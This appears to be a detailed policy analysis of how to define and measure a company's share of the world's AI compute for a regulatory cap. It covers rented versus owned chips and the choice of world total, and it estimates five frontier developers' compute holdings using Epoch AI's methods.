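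A control test gives a steadier result. OpenAI probably can't move Microsoft's chips from serving customers to training its next model, so those chips would count as Microsoft's. This suits a cap meant to limit a developer's research. If the cap is instead meant to limit how much of the world's AI work depends on one company's models, the chips should count as OpenAI's. A control test would also give developers a reason to let partners serve more of their customers, which would free their own chips for research. Rijo reports that Anthropic already pays cloud fees on nearly half of its sales.

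### Chips that run advertising and search

Google and Meta use many of their AI chips to rank search results, recommend videos and choose advertisements, work that has little to do with frontier models. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025. Epoch AI estimates from this and other evidence that 46% of Google's operating chips served DeepMind's research and models. On the same assumptions, about a third served cloud customers' other work and about a fifth ran Google's remaining products.

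A cap that counted everything Google uses itself, including advertising but not cloud rentals, would count about two-thirds of the company's chips. That would be 17% of the world total if Google has 4 million H100e in operation, or 14% if it has 3.4 million, as in Epoch AI's more recent model. Google would therefore exceed a 16% limit under the first figure but not the second.

Leaving out advertising and search would bring Google well under the limit, but even the companies may find that boundary hard to draw. DeepMind's models produce AI Overviews, the written summaries in Google's search results. Meta's recommendation systems are large transformers, like the networks behind chatbots, and Meta trains them on thousands of GPUs. Outsiders can estimate the division only very roughly, with a 90% interval of 33% to 81% for the fraction of Meta's operating chips that its frontier lab used.

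An exemption would also be easy to abuse. Many of these chips can do either job, so a company could classify a cluster as advertising hardware until it needed the cluster for a training run. Counting every AI chip the group uses would be safer, though a company could then reach the cap mainly because it had a large advertising business.

### Counting a chip twice

Counting each rented chip for both its owner and its user would avoid having to choose between them, but the shares would add up to more than 100%. The owners' shares alone total 100%. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the compute they use, so they would add another 11% and 7%, bringing the total to at least 118% before counting any other customers. A chip rented through an intermediary such as Microsoft could be counted three times.

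This is acceptable if the regulator only wants to check each company against the limit. Two companies can both have some control over the same chip, and the regulator can check separately whether each has control over too much of the world's compute. A 20% limit would still guarantee at least five owners and at least five users.

Double counting causes errors when someone adds shares together, for instance to find the top five companies' combined total. It would also be wrong to base fees or quotas on double-counted shares, unless the owner and the user were each meant to pay. Within a corporate group, a chip that one subsidiary leases to another must count only once.

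The worst mistake would be to count rented chips twice in the world total. Suppose there are 20 million H100e in the world and owners rent out 8 million of them. If the regulator adds up what every company reports, and both owners and renters report the rented chips, it gets 28 million. A company with 4 million would then appear to have 14% instead of 20%, an error in the company's favor.

The "either" rule is the hardest to avoid by rewriting contracts. A company's total still includes chips that it sells to a special-purpose vehicle and leases back, because it uses them, and chips that it rents out, because it owns them. To lower its total, it has to give up both owning and using some of its chips. But a cloud company would reach the limit through chips that its customers use, and might have to stop building data centers that smaller developers need.

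Separate limits on ownership and use would be better. The ownership cap could be fairly loose, perhaps 30%, to leave room for cloud companies, while the use cap could be 16%. Both would apply to whole corporate groups, and the shares of ownership and of use would each add up to 100%. For the use cap, the regulator should count all the capacity a group has available for its own work, even when idle. Otherwise a developer could pass an inspection by switching off its spare chips for the day.

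## Defining the world total

After deciding which chips belong to a company, the regulator has to choose a world total to divide them by. That total could be every AI chip ever sold, the chips now in operation, the chips in clusters above a certain size, or only the compute that frontier developers use.

The choice of world total can triple a company's share. The table divides OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e by each total. That figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and is based on the power capacity of the data centers OpenAI rents.

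| World total at the end of 2025 | Million H100e | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|
| All AI chips sold | 20 | 9% |
| Chips in operation, if installation takes one quarter | 16 | 11% |
| Chips in operation, if installation takes two quarters | 12 | 15% |
| Chips in large data centers (rough) | 7 | up to 24% |
| Compute used by the five largest US developers | 6.1 | 28% |

OpenAI would comply with a 16% cap on its share of all chips sold or in operation, but would far exceed the same cap on its share of the five developers' compute.

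### What each total would measure

A company's share of all chips sold shows how much of the world's supply it has acquired, including chips it keeps in storage. This measure suits a cap on ownership, because a rule that ignored stored chips would let a company stockpile chips that its rivals couldn't use and the regulator wouldn't count.

A company's share of the chips in operation shows how much of the world's AI computing it can do today, so this measure suits a cap on use. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e were in working data centers, so 11% to 15% is a fairer measure of its share than 9%. The 9% figure compares running chips with a total that includes chips still in boxes.

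The numerator and denominator should always count the same thing, either all chips sold or only those running. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned roughly 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which about 4 million were running if installation takes three months. Google's share is 25% whether it is calculated from chips sold (5 of 20 million) or chips running (4 of 16 million). But dividing Google's running chips by all chips sold would give 20%, and dividing all its chips by the world's running chips would give 31%.

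Counting only large clusters would show who could train a very large model, since that requires many closely connected chips. The closest thing to such a count is Epoch AI's database of large data centers. The sites in it held an estimated 46% of the world's operating AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. If the fraction was the same a year earlier, these sites had about 7.4 million of the 16 million H100e then in operation. OpenAI's share of that 7.4 million would be 24% if all its compute was at these sites, and less if some was elsewhere.

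The database has no fixed minimum size, but a legal rule would need one, and the results would depend heavily on it. The two largest sites that Epoch AI tracks are SpaceX's Colossus 2, with 1.475 million H100e, and a data center in Abilene, Texas, with 1.019 million, which Oracle owns and OpenAI uses. If the minimum were 1 million H100e, only these two would count, and SpaceX would own 59% of the total. With a minimum of 750,000, three more sites would qualify, and SpaceX's share would fall to 30%.

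Any fixed minimum would also become outdated quickly. When Colossus 1 became the world's largest AI data center in September 2024, it had 100,000 H100e. The size of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 launched, according to Epoch AI, and Colossus 2 is now almost 15 times as large as Colossus 1 was. Companies could also disagree about where one cluster ends and another begins. Meta's Prometheus, for example, is spread over several sites.

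Dividing by frontier developers' compute would show who is ahead in the race to build the best models. By Epoch AI's central estimates, OpenAI had 28% of the five developers' total, Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 19%, Meta 16% and SpaceXAI 10%. A 16% cap would not work with this denominator, because five shares that add up to 100% average 20%, so at least one developer would always be over the limit. All developers could comply only if there were at least seven of them.

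A developer's share of this total also depends on who else is on the list. If the regulator added a sixth developer with 1 million H100e, OpenAI's share would fall from 28% to 24%, even though no developer's compute had changed. Every developer near the cap would want the regulator to add more developers to the list.

### Why "frontier" has no settled boundary

Epoch AI chose its five developers because they probably had the most compute, and it says they don't necessarily have the best models. It knows little about the scale of Microsoft's and Amazon's own frontier work, which could be large. It also acknowledges that it has no definition of a "frontier" use of compute, and gives video and image generation as examples of work that might or might not qualify.

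The boundary could instead depend on the chip. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) counted only chips with a TPP of at least 4,000 and a performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters) of at least 4. Nvidia's A100, its best chip in 2021, just passes. Nvidia's H20 fails, and so does Google's TPUv5e, which has a TPP of about 3,100.

This exclusion has little effect on the total. Epoch AI's figures show sales of about 2.4 million of those two chips in 2024, but they amount to only about 430,000 H100e, or 2% of the total at the end of 2025. Because slow chips add little to a total measured by speed, a regulator that set a low minimum speed would not have to track them, and no one's share would change much. The main exception is inference, because TPP understates how useful the H20 is for it.

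A higher minimum, meant to include only chips fit for training the best models, would need regular revision. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years across designs. The H100 came out in late 2022, so on this pattern developers would stop using it to train frontier models about now. If a regulator then removed it from the count, the shares of companies with newer chips would suddenly rise, even though H100s can still run models and research experiments.

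It would be safer for a legal rule to count all AI chips above a low minimum speed and set the percentage accordingly. The regulator would then have to classify chips, which have published specifications, but not developers or their projects.

### Estimating sales from chipmakers' revenue

The most detailed public total comes from Epoch AI, which adds up estimated sales by each chip designer. For Nvidia, Epoch AI takes the AI hardware revenue the company reports each quarter, splits it among chip models using executives' comments to investors, and divides each model's revenue by its estimated average price.

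In the quarter ending in January 2025, for example, Nvidia had about $11 billion of revenue from its new Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's price range for the GB200 is $33,000 to $42,000, which implies that Nvidia sold between 262,000 and 333,000 chips. The middle of that range is about 295,000 chips, or roughly 740,000 H100e. Two of the three months fell in 2024, so about two-thirds of the chips belong in that year's total.

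The prices are the weakest part of this calculation. Nvidia doesn't publish them, large customers get discounts, and some of the revenue comes from complete servers, which contain other parts. Nvidia's statements provide a check. Its chief executive said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million Hoppers (the generation that includes the H100 and H200) and the equivalent of 3 million Blackwells outside China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The model's total number of chips is only 2% below Nvidia's, but it includes fewer of the faster chips, so its total in H100e is about 7% lower.

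Other chip designers reveal less. Google doesn't say how many TPUs it buys, so Epoch AI estimates the number from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and a price estimated from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Huawei, Epoch AI relies on outside analysts.

Such estimates can be far off, as Amazon's chips show. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* originally estimated that two data centers Amazon had built for Anthropic held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips, and guessed that these were about half of all Trainium2s, which implies a total of 2.6 million. Amazon later disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million in total by early 2026. The difference of 1.2 million chips equals nearly 800,000 H100e, or 4% of the world total, although some of those chips might exist but not yet be installed.

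Dean used a different method, based on how many chips factories can produce rather than on chip designers' revenue. Dean's forecast for 2025 was the equivalent of 9 million H100-sized chips, on average 1.22 times as fast as an H100, or about 11 million H100e. Dean expected the cumulative total to reach 18 million H100e by the end of that year, 10% below Epoch AI's later estimate. Dean's total for the end of 2024 was 8.5 million, while Epoch AI's estimate that the stock tripled in 2025 implies only about 6.7 million. Two reasonable methods can therefore disagree by about a quarter, and a company with 16% of one total could have 13% or 20% of the other.

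### What the sales total leaves out

Epoch AI covers six chip designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon. It leaves out smaller designers and the chips that Meta designs for itself, which were few in 2025. It also excludes Nvidia's gaming GPUs, which some AI developers use, and assumes zero sales of the L40, a lesser data center chip. These gaps make the total slightly too low, so every share is slightly too high.

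The figures also leave out older chips, since they start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for most of the others, according to Epoch AI. This matters little while the stock is growing fast. If it triples every year, chips more than two years old make up only a ninth of it.

Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, so its total is too high. It thinks a typical chip lasts between three and six years. If every chip were scrapped after four years and the stock grew 2.6-fold a year, only about 2% of all chips ever sold would be that old. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year and stayed there, the figure would be 20%, and ignoring retirements would noticeably understate everyone's share. A regulator could start by ignoring retirements but would have to subtract them if growth slowed this much.

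The regulator would also need a rule on what counts as retiring a chip. If an owner could remove a chip from its total by declaring it obsolete, the owner might keep the chip or sell it to someone who doesn't report it. Requiring proof of destruction would prevent this. The regulator would have to subtract destroyed chips from the world total as well as the owner's total, or the owner's share would come out too low.

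The total excludes chips that Nvidia has made but not sold, but includes those it has sold to server manufacturers, even if they haven't reached a data center yet. The regulator could keep a separate category for chips held by manufacturers and distributors, so that these aren't mistaken for the holdings of an unknown AI company.

Smuggled chips are mostly in the total already, because the designer recorded the original sale. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world total. Sales figures don't identify who has the chips, so smuggling distorts estimates of particular companies' holdings more than it distorts the world total.

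### From sold to operating

The 16 million and 12 million in the table are earlier sales totals. If every chip takes one quarter to install, the chips running at the end of December 2025 are the ones designers had sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. If installation takes two quarters, the running chips are the ones sold by the end of June, about 12 million H100e.

There is little direct evidence about the deployment lag. A chip may first go to a company that builds it into a server, which then has to reach a data center and be installed. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, but by late 2025 it had cut the time to "within weeks." Epoch AI uses a range of half a quarter to two quarters for the lag.

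A problem with a single product can make the lag much longer. In early 2025, overheating in Nvidia's GB200 racks reportedly delayed many installations by months, even after the cloud companies had received the hardware. During that time, an unusually large part of the world's compute had been sold but was not running. A company that had bought mostly older chips would have had a larger share of operating compute than of sales.

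Applying the correct median lag to every chip can still give the wrong total. Epoch AI imagines that two-thirds of chips wait in storage for a year while the rest go straight into use, which makes the median lag one year. Suppose that chipmakers have sold 20 million H100e in total, up from 6.7 million a year ago. Applying a one-year lag to every chip gives 6.7 million in operation. But a third of the 13.3 million sold this past year are also running, so the true figure is 11.1 million, and the simple method misses 40% of it.

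Real lags probably vary less than that, but a regulator shouldn't have to guess. Owners know when they switch their chips on and could report the dates. Until they do, the sales total is the firmer basis for a cap, because companies have to publish their revenue but not when they install their chips.

### The latest total

Epoch AI's overview of AI chips, updated on November 18, 2026, gives a cumulative total only for late 2025, of roughly 20 million chips. The total in H100e is about the same because the average chip sold by then was about as fast as an H100. The two counts are now diverging. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

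The newest figures for 2026 are growth rates. The compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and total capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in one year. An older estimate from Epoch AI gives 3.3-fold annual growth since 2022, but that period includes 2023, when, after the release of ChatGPT, the compute added each quarter was growing about sixfold a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and might reflect a pause between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July.

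These rates allow a rough projection. Designers sold about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, raising the total from 16 million to 20 million. If quarterly sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, designers sold another 19 million in the first nine months of 2026, bringing the total to about 39 million, and it will reach about 49 million at the end of December. Applying the 2.6-fold growth in capacity to the 20 million gives 52 million. Dean's 2025 forecast for the same date was 40 million. Someone calculating shares today would therefore have to use a total somewhere between 40 and 52 million.

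### How a growing total changes shares

Published totals go out of date. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's compute at more than 15 million H100e in January 2026. By May, Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 was about 20 million. A company with 3 million H100e would have up to 20% of the world total using the January figure, but about 15% using the May estimate.

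When a regulator divides a company's current holdings by an old total, the share comes out too high:

$$\text{apparent share} = \text{true share} \times g^{t}$$

Here $g$ is the factor by which the total grows each year and $t$ is the age of the total in years. If the total grows 3.3-fold a year and is three months old, the factor is $3.3^{0.25} = 1.35$, so the apparent share is 35% too high. A company with a true share of 13% would appear to have 17.5% and to breach a 16% cap. The table gives the error for other cases.

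| Age of the total | Error with 2.6-fold growth | Error with 3.3-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 27% | 35% |
| Two quarters | 61% | 82% |
| One year | 160% | 230% |

The error is easy to make with real figures. SpaceX had around 1.4 million H100e at its two Colossus sites in mid-2026, which is 7% of the 20 million in the last published total but only about 4.5% of the 31 million projected for the end of June.

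The opposite mistake, dividing the company's September holdings by a December total, would make its share about 21% too low at the slower growth rate. The regulator should therefore use the same date for both, such as the last day of each quarter. It would then have to wait weeks for chipmakers' results, so a company could be over the cap for a few months before anyone could show it.

A company's own purchases also enlarge the total. Suppose a company owns 4 million of the world's 20 million H100e, or 20%, and wants to reach 25%. Buying 1 million more would give it 5 million, which is 25% of the old total but only 23.8% of the new total of 21 million. The number it needs, $x$, satisfies:

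$$\frac{4 + x}{20 + x} = 0.25 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = 1.33 \text{ million}$$

In general, a company with holdings $h$ in a world total $T$ reaches a share $c$ by adding $(cT - h)/(1 - c)$.

The formula assumes that the company's order leads factories to make extra chips. If factories are already making as many as they can, each chip the company buys is one that a rival doesn't get. The world total then stays the same, and the company needs only 1 million. The same is true if it buys used chips or takes over another company. A regulator reviewing such a takeover should use the smaller number, because the takeover transfers existing chips without adding to the total.

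Rivals' growth usually matters more than either effect. If everyone else's holdings grew 2.6-fold in a year, from 16 million to 41.6 million H100e, the company would need to hold 10.4 million to keep its 20% share and 13.9 million to reach 25%. If it bought only the 1.33 million, its share would fall to 11%.

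## Estimating holdings from public evidence

No AI company publishes a full list of the chips it owns or rents, and outside researchers can't demand one, so they rely on what companies tell investors, what analysts and journalists report, and what can be seen of data centers from outside. Epoch AI publishes two sets of estimates based on this kind of evidence. One estimates how many of the chips sold belong to each owner, and the other estimates how much compute five frontier developers use.

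### Monte Carlo simulation

Nearly all of these estimates come from multiplying several uncertain numbers. Suppose the computers in a data center draw 90 to 110 megawatts and each megawatt supports 700 to 1,100 H100e, both 90% intervals. Multiplying the low ends gives 63,000 H100e, and multiplying the high ends gives 121,000. That range is too wide for a 90% interval, because both inputs are unlikely to be so low, or so high, at the same time.

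A Monte Carlo simulation picks a random value for each input, choosing likely values more often, and multiplies them. It repeats this thousands of times and sorts the results. The middle result (the median) is the central estimate, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th. In this example, the interval is about 68,000 to 112,000 H100e if the two errors are unrelated. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) describes this method and acknowledges "some guesswork" in the input ranges. The simulation can't correct an input range that is too narrow.

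Two companies' estimates can also share an error, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains. Suppose Nvidia sold 8 to 12 million H100e, of which Company A bought 20–22% and Company B 16–18%. A then has 1.6 to 2.6 million and B has 1.3 to 2.2 million. The ranges overlap, but A has more than B whatever Nvidia's total is, because an error in that total changes both estimates by the same proportion.

### Dividing Nvidia's sales among its customers

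Some chips are easy to assign to an owner. Through 2025, Google owned all TPUs and Amazon owned all Trainium chips. Nvidia's chips are much harder to assign because Nvidia has many customers, doesn't publish their names and often sells through server manufacturers.

Nvidia tells investors roughly how much of its data center revenue comes from its largest customers. For most of 2025, it said that "large cloud service providers" accounted for about 50%. For the quarter ending in January 2026, it said that "hyperscalers" accounted for slightly over 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* takes the first phrase to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and the second to include Meta. Meta buys more than a tenth of Nvidia's data center products, so on that reading the five companies' combined share fell from about 60% to just over 50%, even though the two reported figures are nearly the same.

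Epoch AI splits this revenue among the five using estimates from Bloomberg's analysts and the research firm Omdia. Both attribute about twice as much of it to Microsoft as to any other customer.

| Company | Bloomberg, share of Nvidia's total revenue | Omdia, share of Nvidia's total revenue | Epoch AI, share of data center revenue, 2024 | Epoch AI, share of data center revenue, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
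| Microsoft | 19% | 18% | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 8.4% | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 7.4% | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 5.6% | 6.3% | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | no estimate | 4.7% | 5% | 7–8% |

Epoch AI's percentages are higher partly because they leave out Nvidia's other revenue, such as gaming. Omdia counted chips (485,000 for Microsoft and 224,000 for Meta in 2024), and Epoch AI used the ratio between these counts but not the counts themselves, which looked too low. Meta had said it planned to buy 340,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips that year. That would be about 12.5% of the Hoppers Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold in 2024, close to the 11% in the table.

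The analysts' figures end in January 2025, so Epoch AI checked the later shares against capital spending, which companies report every quarter. If Meta's share had stayed at 11%, Nvidia's products would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending in 2025, while Meta was rapidly expanding its AI data centers. Epoch AI therefore raised Meta's share to about 13%. However, its rough calculation of the shares directly from capital spending gave 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft. The check is precise enough to rule out shares that are far off, but not to distinguish between shares two percentage points apart.

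The estimate for Oracle relies even more on capital spending. Oracle spent about $35 billion in the year to November 2025, roughly half as much as Meta, but most of it went on computing equipment because Oracle leases its buildings. If Oracle accounted for 7–8% of Nvidia's sales, it would have bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first nine months of 2025. Its largest site, in Abilene, had about half that number (250,000) by September, which is plausible because Oracle has other large customers.

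The last step is to convert revenue into chips. Hyperscalers pay about 5–10% less than smaller buyers, so each dollar buys them more chips than average. If they are a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, the correction is:

$$\frac{1 - hd}{1 - d}$$

If buyers making up half the market get a 5–10% discount, this comes to between 1.03 and 1.06. For example, if Nvidia's customers outside China bought 10 million H100e, a discounted buyer that accounted for 21% of the revenue from those sales would have about 2.2 million.

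Epoch AI can be more precise about CoreWeave because CoreWeave has disclosed both its power capacity and its number of GPUs. In 2024 CoreWeave added 197,000 GPUs and 290 MW, or 1,472 watts per GPU. By the end of 2025 it had 850 MW but had stopped giving the number of GPUs. Using the watts per chip and Nvidia's sales mix, Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave was running about 497,000 GPUs, equivalent to 781,000 H100s. At typical rental prices, that fleet would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. Including chips awaiting installation, CoreWeave owned the equivalent of about 852,000 H100s, or 4% of the world total, with a 90% interval of 811,000 to 866,000.

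About a quarter of the computing power of Nvidia chips belongs to owners that Epoch AI doesn't name. That is more than 3 million H100e, or about 16% of the world total, so a company at the cap could in principle be hidden there, though this is unlikely. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 specialist AI cloud companies in the US and Europe combined. The estimate for this unnamed group is also sensitive to accounting errors. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that it was about 1 million H100e too high until Epoch AI corrected a mistake with Oracle's chips in April 2026.

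### OpenAI's compute from its electricity use

OpenAI owns almost no chips, so sales figures don't show how much compute it has. Its finance chief, Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, wrote that OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of compute in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. Epoch AI converts the last figure into H100e using these inputs:

| Input | Central value | 90% interval |
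|---|---|---|
| Disclosed power | 1,900 MW | fixed |
| Rounding | 0 MW | −34 to +34 MW |
| Adjustment in case the figure isn't IT power | × 0.99 | 0.73 to 1.05 |
| Other errors in the figure | × 1.04 | 0.90 to 1.20 |
| **Resulting IT power** | **1,950 MW** | **1,441 to 2,291 MW** |
| Deployment lag | 1 quarter | 0.5 to 2 quarters |
| IT power as a multiple of server power | 1.14 | 1.00 to 1.35 |
| **OpenAI's compute** | **1.74 million H100e** | **1.25 to 2.19 million** |

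Friar didn't specify whether the 1.9 GW was IT power alone or also included cooling and other building loads. Epoch AI puts a 90% chance on it being IT power, because technology companies usually quote IT power. In the other 10% of draws, it divides the figure by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7 to remove the building loads. Those draws are the main reason the interval for IT power extends further below the central value than above it.

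The next step is to estimate which chips used the power. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on contracts lasting several years, so Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI keeps its old chips and that each year's additions match the mix Nvidia was selling. It divides the added power among chip models according to their share of the total power of the chips Nvidia sold. If Nvidia sold equal numbers of a 1,500-watt chip and a 1,000-watt chip, the 1,500-watt chip would account for 60% of the added power.

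The deployment lag matters because Nvidia began selling Blackwells in quantity only around the end of 2024. With a longer lag, more of the chips that OpenAI started using in 2025 would be older Hoppers, which do less computation per watt. Epoch AI finds that uncertainty about the lag alone can lower the estimate of compute per megawatt by 17% or raise it by 16%.

The servers that hold the chips use about 1,275 watts per H100 and 1,833 watts per GB200. Multiplying by 1.14 for networking and other equipment gives the 1,453 and 2,090 watts used earlier to compare chips by power. The central estimate has 1.48 Hoppers for every Blackwell, so leaving out less common models, the average compute per megawatt is:

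$$\frac{1.48 \times 1 + 1 \times 2.53}{1.48 \times 1{,}453 + 1 \times 2{,}090} \times 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 945 \text{ H100e}$$

At that rate, 1,900 MW would support 1.8 million H100e. The full model gives slightly less, 1.74 million, partly because it includes some older A100s. The estimate depends heavily on the mix of chips, since the same 1,900 MW would support 1.3 million H100e if every chip were an H100 and 2.3 million if every chip were a GB200.

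### OpenAI's compute from its spending

Researchers can also estimate how much compute a developer rents from how much it pays. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. The total for 2025 understates what it was renting in December, because spending rose throughout the year. If it rose smoothly, OpenAI was spending at a rate of about $24.4 billion a year by the end. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year and a rental price of $1.70 per H100e-hour gives:

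$$\frac{24.4 \text{ billion}}{1.70 \times 8{,}760} \approx 1.64 \text{ million H100e}$$

We chose $1.70 so that the calculation reproduces Epoch AI's central estimate. Epoch AI allows for a range of prices and growth patterns, and its 90% interval is 1.14 to 2.41 million.

The two methods' central estimates differ by only 6%. This close agreement is partly luck, because both intervals are wide and the estimates for the end of 2024 were further apart. The spending method gave 506,000 H100e for that date, about a third more than the power method's 384,000. The spending estimate still supports reading the 1.9 GW as IT power alone. If that figure included building loads, OpenAI would have had only just over 1 million H100e, which is below the bottom of the spending interval. Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI disclosed its power directly, while the spending method needs assumptions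 about both prices and timing.

### Anthropic's compute from a rival's memo

Anthropic hadn't disclosed its power capacity, so Epoch AI used OpenAI's estimate, from an April 2026 memo to investors, that Anthropic had 1.4 GW in 2025. The newsletter writer taekim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, quotes OpenAI's conclusion that Anthropic was "operating on a meaningfully smaller curve." OpenAI sent the memo just after Anthropic had announced a more powerful model, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI had an obvious reason to make its rival look small, and Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW.

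Anthropic's chips are also more varied than OpenAI's. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 used about 52% of Anthropic's power, with an interval of 35% to 70%. Trainium2s provide about 754 H100e per megawatt, while Anthropic's Nvidia chips and TPUs average 977. The blended average is 865 H100e per megawatt, which gives a total of 1.19 million H100e. The total is less sensitive to errors in the chip mix than to errors in the memo, since raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers it by only 15%.

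One check is the capacity of the data centers Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that a site in Indiana held about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025 and that another in Mississippi, which Anthropic probably also used, held about 200,000. Anthropic rented many other chips from Amazon and Google, so it plausibly had more than 1 million H100e in total.

Spending data suggest a lower figure for Anthropic. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, although the memo put its power at about 74% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests several possible reasons for the gap, including a late surge in Anthropic's spending, cheaper chips and different accounting.

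Anthropic's share prospectus, published in October 2026, helps test the late-surge explanation. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Forlini puts the second quarter at $5.6 billion, which leaves $3.3 billion for the first quarter, or $13.2 billion a year. Because spending was rising, the rate at the end of December was probably lower. If Anthropic had 1.19 million H100e by then, it was paying at most about $1.27 per H100e-hour, a quarter less than the $1.70 that fits OpenAI's spending. A late surge therefore can't explain the whole gap. Anthropic's heavy use of Trainiums and TPUs makes the lower price believable. If it paid $1.70 instead, it had at most about 890,000 H100e, near the bottom of Epoch AI's interval.

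### DeepMind and Meta: the problem of internal allocation

Google and Meta own most of the chips their AI labs use, so Epoch AI starts from the owner estimates. For Google, it begins with 4.98 million H100e and assumes that 69% were running, which leaves 3.42 million. It then has to estimate how many of those DeepMind used, because Google doesn't publish that number.

When Google put its cloud business at about half of its machine-learning compute, it didn't specify whether it was measuring electricity, money or computing speed, which can give quite different shares. DeepMind's models use some of each half, because Google Cloud also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's share at 35% of the cloud half, with an interval of 20% to 61%, and 57% of the rest, with an interval of 40% to 81%:

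$$0.5 \times 35\% + 0.5 \times 57\% = 46\%$$

That gives DeepMind about 1.58 million H100e. The 57% is probably the weakest number in the calculation. One piece of evidence for it comes from the accounts of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which list $16.76 billion in 2025 for "Alphabet-level activities", mainly AI research and development. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development that year and used roughly 900,000 H100e for it. DeepMind's chips cost less to run, so a similar budget could have supported about 1 million H100e of research. But the $16.76 billion also covers legal costs and philanthropy, and the accounts don't show how much of the research money went on staff.

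SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training used about 40% of Google's total compute. Adding the chips that run Gemini for consumers could easily bring DeepMind above 50%. If the cloud business had the other half, nothing would be left for advertising, maps or translation. Either SemiAnalysis's figure is too high or the two sources are measuring different things.

For Meta, Epoch AI starts with 2.31 million H100e owned and 1.72 million running, and attributes about half to Meta Superintelligence Labs. Analysts said on a podcast in mid-2025 that recommendation systems used 50–60% of Meta's GPUs, while SemiAnalysis attributed about half the compute Meta added that year to the lab. Epoch AI describes its wide range for the lab's share as "pretty rough."

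Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, but most of its AI spending could still have gone to the lab and similar work. Suppose AI took 70% of Meta's capital spending and the core business took 51%, including the 30% unrelated to AI. The core business's AI systems would then get 21% of the total, or 30% of the AI spending, leaving 70% of the AI spending for the lab and similar work.

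Meta had also started renting compute. Its known contracts were worth $7–8 billion a year, but most had probably not begun, judging partly by a filing from CoreWeave, one of the suppliers. Only two customers each accounted for more than 10% of CoreWeave's $2 billion revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI is nearly certain they were Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta must therefore have been paying CoreWeave at most $800 million a year, about a third of the contract's full rate. Epoch AI's median estimate for all Meta's rented compute is 91,000 H100e, which brings the lab's total to about 1 million.

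### SpaceXAI's two large sites

SpaceXAI is the easiest of the five to estimate because it used most of its compute at two sites whose chips SpaceX has described publicly. At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 had about 276,000 H100e, and the first phase of Colossus 2 added 278,000. Satellite images suggest that the second phase wasn't running in January, so Epoch AI gives only a one-in-three chance that any of it was running in December. Epoch AI also adds 30,000 to 122,000 H100e for rented chips and smaller sites, a loose estimate based on SpaceX's accounts, which combine cloud rental with other infrastructure costs.

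Epoch AI has published two median estimates from this evidence: 635,000 H100e (interval 587,000 to 787,000) in its documentation and 615,000 H100e (interval 551,000 to 700,000) in its launch announcement. The lower estimate equals the sum of the first phase and the rented chips, with nothing from the second phase. The gap is small, but it shows that modeling choices can change an estimate even when a company has disclosed most of the facts.

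### The five developers compared

Epoch AI published these estimates for December 2025 in September 2026:

| Developer | Median H100e | 90% interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.7 | Meaning of 1.9 GW, mix of chips |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.5 | Share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.0 | A rival's estimate of its power |
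| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.7 | Share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.3 | Timing of Colossus 2, rented chips |

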